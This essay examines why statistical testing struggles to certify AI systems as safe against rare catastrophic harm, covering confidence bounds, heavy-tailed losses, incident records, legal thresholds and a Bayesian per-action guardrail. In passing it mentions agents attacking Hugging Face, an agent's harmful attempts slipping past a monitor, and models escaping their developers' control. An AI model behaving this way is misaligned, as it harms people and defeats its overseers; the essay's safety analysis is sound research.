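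Even showing that a system is dangerous requires enough data for a failure to occur. Zhu and Duchi prove that a test can detect that average harm is too high only if the distribution of harm differs enough from every acceptable distribution to be noticeable in n cases. For the system that fails once in 100 million uses, this takes well over 100 million trials. With 300 million, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Outside a simulation, detecting the danger this way would require a catastrophe to happen.

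The asymmetry also depends on counting only harms. If a regulator subtracts benefits from harms, the result can be negative. Unless the benefits have a known ceiling, an enormous unseen benefit could then offset any observed loss, so the regulator could not use data to establish either danger or safety.

### A known but enormous bound

A tester who knows B can also put an upper limit on the average loss. B minus each loss is never negative, so the tester can find a lower limit on its average, and subtracting that limit from B gives the upper limit.

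After n harmless uses, no valid 95% method that relies only on the data can put the upper limit on average loss below about 3B/n for large n, where B is the loss from a failure. Suppose a system causes this loss with probability q and otherwise does no harm, so its average loss is qB. If a method's upper limit after n harmless uses is below qB, the method is wrong whenever the sample contains no failure, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A valid 95% method can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so its limit must be at least qB for every q at which (1 − q)ⁿ is above 0.05. This includes every q below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

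Gaffke's test attains this minimum. Applied to B minus the loss, it gives a limit of exactly B(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) after n harmless uses. Learned-Miller and Thomas studied the resulting interval, and its validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. Ming and colleagues found that the test can be improved for some samples, but no improvement that uses only the data can lower the limit for a sample without harm. They also describe a valid version that multiplies the p-value for such a sample by a random number between 0 and 1. This lowers the limit to about 2B/n on average, but two testers with the same data can get different limits.

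The table omits the randomised version and shows how many harmless uses a tester must observe to establish, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most one death per million uses. The times are based on ten billion chatbot prompts a day, which is a round number for illustration, not a measurement.

| Known bound B, in deaths | Uses needed with the best possible method | Time at ten billion prompts a day | Uses needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
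|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 26 seconds | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 3 billion | 7 hours | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹² | 300 days | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6,600 years | about 10³² |

In the last row, Hoeffding's inequality needs about four thousand trillion times as many uses as the best method, but even the best method would require 6,600 years of use. If people sent ten times as many prompts, it would still take 660 years. The system and its users would have to stay the same throughout, and someone would have to check that each use was harmless.

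Accepting less confidence does not help much. At 50% confidence the limit is about 0.69B/n, and the wait at ten billion prompts a day is still about 1,500 years. Conformal risk control has no separate confidence level, but it requires n ≥ B/α − 1, which comes to 8 × 10¹⁵ uses, or about 2,200 years at the same rate.

Whether 8 billion deaths is the right bound for harm from AI is a separate question. The required sample size is proportional to the bound B, so if a bound of a million deaths could be justified, less than a year of use would be enough.

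### Are such distributions contrived?

An obvious objection is that the proof chooses a strange distribution after the sample size is set, whereas a real system's failure rate doesn't depend on how much testing is done. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, ordinary confidence intervals become accurate as the sample grows, and statisticians use them routinely.

The necessary sample size depends on the unknown distribution. The t-interval, the standard interval for a mean, adds a margin proportional to the sample's standard deviation. After a million harmless trials that standard deviation is zero, so the upper limit is zero deaths, even for the system that kills 80 people per use on average. The textbook chapter *Classical Nonparametrics* notes that over all distributions with a finite variance, the t-interval's worst-case chance of containing the true mean tends to zero, however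 large the sample.

Milder failures occur with quite ordinary data. The chapter reports a simulation of nominal 95% t-intervals for several distributions:

| Distribution | Intervals containing the true centre, n = 10 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 95% |
| Cauchy (symmetric, very heavy tails) | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Exponential (skewed) | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Log-normal (more strongly skewed) | 83.9% | 89.6% |

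The intervals worked well for symmetric data, even with very heavy tails, but poorly for skewed data. Harm is usually skewed, with many zeros and a few large losses. A sample that misses the large losses has a low average and a low standard deviation, so its interval tends to be too low.

The stronger reply to the objection is that a rare, severe failure has the same form as the distribution in the proof. Suppose a model answers questions about biology, and one user in 100 million has the skill and intention to turn its answers into a weapon. Nearly every use is harmless, and a tiny share is catastrophic. Nobody had to design this distribution to defeat a statistical test. Safety testers worry about such cases because they are plausible, so a method that excludes them by assumption leaves out much of the problem.

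One could answer that a particular value such as q = 10⁻⁸ is improbable, and start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The result then depends mostly on the prior. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n harmless trials is 1/(n + 2). After a million harmless trials, with 8 billion deaths per failure, the expected harm is still about 8,000 deaths per use. To get a reassuring answer, the regulator would need a prior that already makes catastrophic failure extremely unlikely, and the trials cannot justify that prior.

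### What outside knowledge can do

The dangerous mixture combines a frequency q with a loss M. A known limit on M gives a bound on the average loss. Without that limit, it may be enough to know how much rare, large losses can add to the average. A known minimum for q would also help. If a tester had good reason to believe that every kind of failure occurs at least once in 10 million uses, 30 million harmless trials would be strong evidence that a given kind is absent. But it's hard to see what would justify such a belief, particularly for failures that depend on one unusual user.

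Identifying where the harm can arise is more promising. Suppose an analysis shows that only requests about pathogens can lead to mass deaths, and that these make up at most one use in 100,000. The tester can then sample only those requests, which reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 100,000. With B at 8 billion deaths and the same tolerance of one death per million uses, 240 billion harmless trials would be enough, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁶. If the tester could also justify a bound of a million deaths, 30 million trials would be enough. The reduction depends entirely on the claim that all other requests are safe, which the trials on pathogens do not test.

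Engineers who simulate computer systems face the same problem when they estimate an average cost or running time. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out that no statistical method is valid for an unbounded total whose distribution is unknown, so they derive a bound from the system's structure. For example, if an agent can take at most 100 actions and each costs at most $50, the total cannot exceed $5,000. Both limits come from the system's description, without simulation.

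For runs without a fixed length, Budde and colleagues prove that average harm can still be bounded if every run is certain to finish eventually. The engineer needs upper limits on the number of states and on the harm each state can add, and a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. Together these limit how often very long runs occur and therefore how much they can add to the average. The resulting guarantees are impractical even for small systems. With 20 states and transition probabilities as low as 10%, the guaranteed chance of finishing within the next 20 steps may be only about 10⁻²⁰. For an AI agent on the open internet, there is no usable list of states.

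Budde and colleagues therefore recommend lower limits for such runs in practice. These are valid without an upper bound and approach the true average as the number of simulations grows. A lower limit can help an engineer find out whether a system is too slow, but a regulator needs the upper limit to judge whether it is safe.

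## Is harm from AI bounded, and how heavy is its tail?

The simplest argument for a bound is that the world is finite. An AI system cannot kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive or destroy more than the several hundred trillion dollars of wealth that exists. Loss counted in present lives or present property therefore has a finite bound B.

These two ceilings differ greatly in dollar terms, so a bound in dollars depends on whether the tester prices deaths or counts only property. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. At that price, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's wealth.

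The argument also leaves out people not yet born. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calculates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if it supports a billion at a time for another billion years. If digital minds spread through the reachable universe, they could have at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience. Both numbers are lower limits on the possible loss from extinction, and nobody has a convincing upper limit. Because the required sample grows in proportion to B, using even the smaller number would multiply the testing time by more than a million.

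Whether to count these lives is an ethical question. Some philosophers hold that only people who exist at some time can be harmed, so people who are never born lose nothing and B stays near 8 billion. Discounting the future also gives a finite total, with a bound that depends on the discount rate. An endless series of equal annual losses counts as about 100 times one year's loss at a rate of 1% a year, and about 1,000 times at 0.1%.

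A third view is that the ceiling exists but is too high to matter in any sample. Suppose every disaster kills at least 1,000 people and deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.6, capped at a ceiling. The average disaster kills about 230,000 people if the ceiling is 80 million deaths, and about 1.4 million if it is 8 billion. Yet 92% of samples of 72 disasters contain no loss above 80 million, so they look the same under either ceiling. This view seems the most accurate for deaths among people now alive, because those deaths are bounded but the data provide almost no information about the bound's effect.

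### The dismal theorem

A loss can be bounded in one unit and unbounded in another. Nobody can lose more than 100% of their consumption, but economists usually measure a loss's severity with a utility function, and many common utility functions have no lower bound. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used this fact to prove what he called the dismal theorem. His main example was global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among comparable dangers.

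The theorem has four premises:

- The uncertain quantity is y, the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. If y is −1, consumption has fallen to 37% of today's level.
- An extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has less. Its value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. With γ = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, every halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
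- Nobody knows how widely y varies. The analyst starts with a prior in which the weight of each possible spread s is proportional to s^(−j), then updates it with n observations.
- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

The unknown spread makes the tail heavy. If y has a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of a large drop falls faster than exponentially with its size. An analyst who has to estimate the spread must average over all the values that the observations leave possible, which produces a power-law tail. The probability density of a drop of size |y| then falls roughly as |y|^(−(n + j)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as e^(γ|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite for the same reason. More observations make the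 tail thinner, but these expectations stay infinite for any finite number of observations.

The infinity comes from very strange outcomes. With n + j = 20 and γ = 2, the product of the two terms falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹² at y = −10, then rises to about 7 × 10⁴⁶ at y = −100. At y = −100, the whole world would consume about 10⁻³⁰ dollars' worth of goods a year, and people would have died long before consumption fell that low.

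Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption at the level where society perishes. He derives the floor from a number, here called V, that measures how much extra consumption society would demand to accept a small added risk of its own end. He takes V to be about 100 times annual consumption for an individual's death. It should be much higher for the end of civilisation, but nobody knows how much. The table uses his formulas with γ = 2. The 83% is his own figure, and the other shares come from the same calculation.

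| V, as a multiple of annual consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Under the exact theorem, for any given amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as V does.

### Capping the value of catastrophe

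William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty (*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, 2009). A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Since no society behaves this way, Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

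Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is heavy enough. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when risk aversion, γ, is at least a. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated an exponent of about 4.2, so γ would have to be about 4 or more, which he considers higher than people normally show. For falls of more than 70%, however, the exponent is only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which leaves a smaller margin. Nordhaus notes that this standard error is too small because his ten-year periods overlap, and that the most extreme points all come from Liberia's collapse.

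Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that if the value of an extra unit of consumption is limited, its expected value is finite however heavy the tail. Depending on the limit, a light-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agrees that a cap is easy to add, but argues that it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on obscure details of how the analyst cut off the tail. The table above supports him, since raising V from 100 to 1,000 increases the recommended sacrifice from a third of all consumption to five-sixths, and no observation of past disasters could show which V is right.

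In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) considers capping utility the most convincing reply. Other critics had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved means only that society should save something, possibly far less than everything it has. Millner answers that this assumes the savings are certain to survive the catastrophe. He has more sympathy for objections to the prior. Another standard way to represent ignorance gives an exponential prior for the spread, which makes the tail light. But he thinks physical arguments can restore the heavy tail, since consumption would reach zero at some finite temperature.

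Setting a cap on harm requires value judgments. Millner shows that even if every person's utility has a floor, the combined welfare of society may have none, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. He also criticises the usual models for ignoring changes in population. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, in which an additional life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a set level. This approach gives catastrophes less weight, but it would also treat the loss of future generations as less bad.

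In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three detailed climate-economy models 100,000 times each with varying inputs and estimated the tail index of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Two models, DICE and PAGE, gave indices well above 2, so the mean and variance are finite. PAGE's light tail is partly an assumption, however, because the model draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed end points. The third model, FUND, gave indices below 1 at low discount rates, which implies an infinite mean. Anthoff and Tol also collected 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The tail index of these estimates was slightly above 1, but not by enough to rule out an infinite mean.

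The philosopher Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities an adviser should take into account. A tester who chooses a value of B for an AI system must also decide which possibilities to take into account.

### How AI could produce a heavy tail

The shape of the tail below the ceiling also matters, because it determines how often very large losses occur. Such losses can happen when many copies of a system fail together. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of making an error that costs $1,000. The average loss is $1 million a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing more than $1.2 million in a day is less than one in 100 million. If the errors instead come from a shared flaw that affects every copy on one day in 1,000, the average is still $1 million a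 day, but the loss on that one day is $1 billion.

Copies of a model could plausibly share flaws because they have identical weights, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. But shared flaws do not necessarily create a power law. The loss cannot exceed the number of copies times the harm each can do, so the tail is heavy over a wide range only if the number of affected copies varies over many orders of magnitude.

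Harm that spreads by itself can produce that variation. Malicious code, or an agent that copies itself, might spread from each infected machine to R others on average. In the standard model, the outbreak always stops if R is below 1, and its average size is 1/(1 − R). That is 10 machines for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. At exactly R = 1, the chance that an outbreak exceeds n machines falls only as 1/√n, and the mean size is infinite. Above 1, some outbreaks grow until they run out of vulnerable machines or somebody stops them.

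Not knowing R has an effect like the one Weitzman found for an unknown spread. If R is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected size of an outbreak is infinite, even though it is finite for every particular value of R below 1. The number of vulnerable machines limits the size of an outbreak, but that limit is again high.

### Damage that jumps past a threshold

A third possibility is that harm stays near zero until some quantity crosses a critical value, then jumps. Perrier (2025) models this mathematically in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The quantity, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of an attack, varies randomly around the threshold. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that losses beyond it have a Pareto-like tail.

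Let d be the amount by which the quantity exceeds the threshold. What we can conclude about the tail depends on how damage varies with d, and there are two very different cases.

If damage is d^(−p), where d is the distance past the threshold and p is positive, it grows without limit as d approaches zero. The loss exceeds y only when d is smaller than y^(−1/p). If the random quantity has a positive, roughly constant probability density near the threshold, the chance of this is proportional to y^(−1/p). The loss therefore has a power-law tail with index 1/p, whatever the distribution looks like elsewhere, and its mean is infinite when p is 1 or more.

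If damage is instead d^p, it grows with the distance d. A loss exceeds y only when d exceeds y^(1/p), so the tail of the loss comes from the tail of the random quantity. The table gives examples, assuming the quantity has crossed the threshold.

| Damage | Distribution of d | Chance of a loss above 100 | Chance of a loss above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
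| √d | Exponential with mean 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| d² | Exponential with mean 1 | 0.005% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| d² | Pareto with tail index 1, starting at 1 | 10% | 1% |

Perrier's argument mixes the two cases. The theorem equates the chance of a loss above y with the chance that the quantity exceeds the threshold by at least an offset that must shrink to zero as y grows. The proof assumes that damage becomes infinite at the threshold, as in the first case. It then uses a formula in which damage grows with distance from the threshold and derives an offset proportional to y^(1/p), which contradicts the theorem because it grows without limit.

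The theorem also fails even if the offset shrinks to zero. The chance of a loss above y would then approach the chance of crossing the threshold as y grew, so every crossing would have to cause an infinite loss. In the case where damage does diverge, extreme losses occur only when the quantity lies in a narrow band just above the threshold.

The paper's worked example belongs to the second case. It describes the system by a potential, x³ − ax, whose low points are the stable states. For positive a, the only stable state is x = √(a/3). This is zero at the threshold, a = 0, and grows only as the square root of a, so it doesn't jump, and it has a heavy tail only if a has a very heavy one.

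The first case proves that a threshold can create a power law from an ordinary random quantity. But it is hard to name an AI hazard that fits, because a model slightly above a dangerous level of capability would have to do more damage than one far above it. Perrier offers no data on this point and does not say what the critical quantity would be. A threshold makes sudden harm possible, but a heavy tail would usually need another source, such as a heavy-tailed distribution of attackers' resources.

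### Records of cyber losses, wars and pandemics

Older hazards offer some evidence about losses that spread or escalate. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) fits power laws to the largest data breaches, *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) to the largest wars, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) to the largest epidemics.

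| Hazard | Data | Fitted tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Personal records exposed per event, 2000–2008 | About 0.7 |
| Wars between states | Battle deaths in 95 wars, 1823–2003 | About 0.5 |
| Epidemics | Deaths in 72 outbreaks over some 2,500 years, each with at least 1,000 victims | About 0.6 |

All three indices are below 1, so the mean would be infinite if the power law continued forever. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the power law must eventually stop. Statisticians have methods for bounded losses that look unbounded in the data, and Cirillo and Taleb use one with the world's population as the upper limit.

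The figure for data breaches is the least reliable. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed a decade of American breaches and found that a log-normal distribution described their sizes well. That distribution still has a heavy tail, but its mean and variance are finite. The number of exposed records is also a poor measure of harm, because a breach of 100 million email addresses need not cost a thousand times as much as a breach of 100,000.

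The main dispute about wars is whether one distribution fits the whole period. Clauset found no clear change over time and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) considered wars of all sizes and found that they probably became less deadly around 1950. Counts of battle deaths leave out civilians, who made up much of the death toll in the largest wars.

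The epidemic data include ancient plagues whose death tolls are rough guesses by chroniclers and historians. Corral (2021) reanalysed the data in *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics* and concluded that they are equally compatible with a power law and a log-normal distribution. With 72 events, the two are hard to tell apart, although only the power law has an infinite mean.

### What AI incident records can support

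No comparable estimate exists for AI. The largest public collection, the AI Incident Database, had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Volunteers and editors compile it mainly from news reports. One entry may describe a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match, and another a fake video call used to defraud the engineering firm Arup of about $25 million. Most entries don't give losses in a common unit, so analysts can't fit a tail to the data.

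Assigning a monetary loss to every entry would not solve the problem, because journalists do not choose incidents at random. Suppose that the true tail index is 1.5 and that the chance of a news report rises with the square root of the loss. The tail index among reported incidents is then 1.0, so a distribution with a finite mean appears to have an infinite one. The bias can also run the other way if companies keep their largest losses secret, which makes the recorded tail lighter than the true one.

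The record is also short. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of large losses used. With ten such losses, an estimate of 1.0 is compatible with values from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the mean loss could be infinite or finite. Waiting for more data helps less than it does with earthquakes. Developers replace their models within months and give the new ones more access and longer tasks, so incidents with the chatbots of 2023 are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

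*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can yet list the catastrophes from advanced AI to which an analyst should assign probabilities. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. The paper divides possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An incident database covers only the first group. The paper warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem.

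The older hazards are most informative about harm that AI would cause through them. Suppose that one AI incident in a million is a pandemic with the distribution used earlier (a tail index of 0.6 and at least 1,000 deaths), and that all other incidents have a light tail. At high enough losses, pandemics then determine the tail of AI harm, because the contribution from other incidents becomes negligible. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, these pandemics raise the average number of deaths per incident by about 1.4.

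This is a good reason not to assume a light tail for a system that could help start a pandemic or a war. The exponent itself is harder to apply to AI. A pathogen designed with AI might spread further than natural ones, but many attempts to make one would fail and harm nobody. The comparison is even weaker for harms without precedent, such as a large group of AI agents acting together against their operators.

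## Can a guarantee count bad events instead of measuring harm?

The most common way around an unknown bound is to count bad events instead of measuring harm. The tester defines an unacceptable event, such as an answer that would help someone make a weapon, and scores each case 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. No score can exceed 1, so B = 1 by definition, and the average loss is the probability of the event.

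With B = 1, the 95% limit of about 3B/n after n harmless uses becomes about 3/n. An event more frequent than that would occur at least once in at least 95% of samples of n uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n. Failures in the sample also raise the limit. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

Engineers already work with maximum failure probabilities. The table lists four from Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (2025) and adds the failure-free record that each would require at 95% confidence.

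| Highest permitted failure probability | Where it applies | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per demand | Emergency safety systems, second of four levels | 300 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | Emergency safety systems, strictest level | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | Hardware faults in a car's brakes, all wheels | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | Failures that normally destroy an airliner | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

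### Testing software for aircraft

Software engineers worried about the problem in the last row long before AI systems became capable of much harm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence a long run without failures justifies. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the system runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This is one half when s = t, so even odds of running a billion hours without a failure require a billion failure-free hours first.

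A tester can do better by starting with a strong prior belief in the software, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, the tester wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the tester has to more or less believe it before testing begins.

It is hard to justify such a belief by pointing to a good development process. Suppose a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable programs in n attempts. If we knew nothing about the method's success rate beforehand, the expected chance that the next program is also reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that it isn't, and few companies could show that even one earlier program was reliable enough to count.

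Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the record of failure-free running has to start again after each repair. This is a severe restriction for an AI model that its developer retrains every few months.

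Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether parallel or faster testing could help. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A single copy that just met the target would take 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. They also calculated the time for a single copy if each test took only a tenth of a second:

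| How often the system acts in real use | Expected test time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A short test can cover many years' worth of decisions by a system that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much, because systems that act rarely usually take longer over each decision. For example, if simulating one of an AI agent's daily decisions took six minutes, the test would take nearly 5,000 years instead of 1.3, although a developer could now spread the work over thousands of machines.

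For a chatbot that handles billions of prompts a day, checking the answers is now a bigger obstacle than running enough trials, because checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, as Butler and Finelli pointed out.

Redundancy can make a system look safer than it is. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions and a monitor misses 1% of harmful attempts in testing, multiplying the two rates gives one harmful action in a million. That figure is valid only if the monitor catches the agent's actual attempts at least as well as it caught the test attempts. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for systems in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the programs vote on the answer. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours.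 If the true rate of joint failures were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and the tester would conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### What a count leaves out

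If harm comes only from the event being counted, then

expected harm = probability of the event × average harm when it happens.

Clean trials limit the probability and reveal nothing about the average harm, so they put no limit on the product.

The reason becomes clearer if we write the average loss as an area. For a loss L that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve that gives, for each amount x, the probability that L exceeds x:

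E[L] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, for x from 0 upwards.

After n harmless uses, the tester knows that P(L > x) is at most about 3/n for every x. The expected harm is the area under P(L > x), so if harm cannot exceed B, the expected harm is at most about 3B/n, which is the limit that the best methods reach when B is known. If harm has no maximum, this calculation gives no finite bound on expected harm, however large n is.

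Aviation reintroduces severity by sorting failures into classes. According to Zamalloa-Chion, American guidance for airliners allows "major" failures a probability of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, "hazardous" ones 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, and "catastrophic" ones less than 10⁻⁹. The top class has no stated upper limit on harm, but engineers have a rough unwritten one, because an airliner carries a few hundred people and a crash rarely kills many more than that. A top class for AI, such as "more than a million deaths", would be limited only by the size of the population.

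A count is enough if the regulator's aim is to make the event rare, however much harm it causes, or if all the counted events are about equally bad. It fails when people use it as a substitute for expected harm, and two common practices lead people to use it that way.

A judge, usually a second AI model, can score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible), but the limit of 1 applies to the score, not to the harm. Instructions for a stink bomb and for a nerve agent might score 0.6 and 1.0, although the harm they could do differs by a factor of millions. To turn a limit on the average score into a limit on average harm, the tester needs a number k such that harm never exceeds k times the score. Since the score is at most 1, k is itself a bound on harm. The judge's mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If the judge randomly misses half of the bad answers, then after a test of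 n answers in which it flags none, the limit on the rate of bad answers doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never recognises a particular kind of danger, the test gives no limit for that kind.

The other is the legal threshold. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, concerns "catastrophic risk". In the version in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes of a single incident:

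- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, among other things, risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form.

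This definition is fairly precise as a yes/no variable, but an incident that injures 51 people and one that kills a million both score 1. Ten separate incidents costing $900 million each, with nobody hurt, all score 0. The threshold of 50 people is a political choice, and it was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis. The definition also sets no maximum probability, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of such an incident would not settle whether a model is acceptable. In November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

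### A guardrail that checks each action

Counting can also happen while a system is running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm before each action an agent takes, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. Harm is a variable H that equals 1 or 0, and a separate specification has to define what counts as harm.

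The guardrail uses a list of *theories*. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and it also assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and as data come in, Bayes' rule raises the weight of theories that predicted the data well. The updated weight is the theory's plausibility. The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Following the most pessimistic expert would always be safe but would often block harmless actions, so the guardrail also considers how plausible each theory is.

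Here is an invented case with three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

An ordinary Bayesian estimate adds up the products and gets 0.30. That is too low if B or C is true.

The first theorem applies to independent observations made under unchanging conditions. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, which is B in the example, and uses its probability of harm, 0.50. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the probability chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one. The chosen theory is then no more plausible than the true one but has at least as large a product, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.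 The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed. If C is true in the example, there isn't enough data yet, and 0.50 is an underestimate.

The second theorem does not assume that observations are independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes next. The guardrail ranks theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction c of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. With c = 0.05, it keeps all three theories and estimates 0.90. If c is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action.

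The proof resembles the argument about the gambler in the tests for non-negative losses. One divided by the true theory's plausibility does not rise on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's plausibility always stays above δ times its prior weight, and the guardrail keeps the theory.

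This proof does not require harm to be 0 or 1. If each theory came with an expected harm in deaths or dollars, the highest figure among the kept theories would limit the true one in the same way, as long as every figure was finite. (The first theorem rests on a lemma that does assume a bounded quantity.) This extension does not escape Bahadur and Savage's result, because it still assumes a bound indirectly. The user has to set c without knowing the true theory's prior weight, and therefore has to assume a minimum for it. If the minimum is one in a million, at most a million theories can qualify, because the weights add up to 1. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on that finite list, and a finite list of finite averages has a largest entry, which serves the same purpose as B.

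### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small simulated problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each described by ten binary features. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features bring reward, and the agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible theories about that list. Rewards vary randomly around each option's average. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the device explodes and the run ends, so harm is more likely when the agent does well. They tested each guardrail in 10,000 runs of at most 25 steps.

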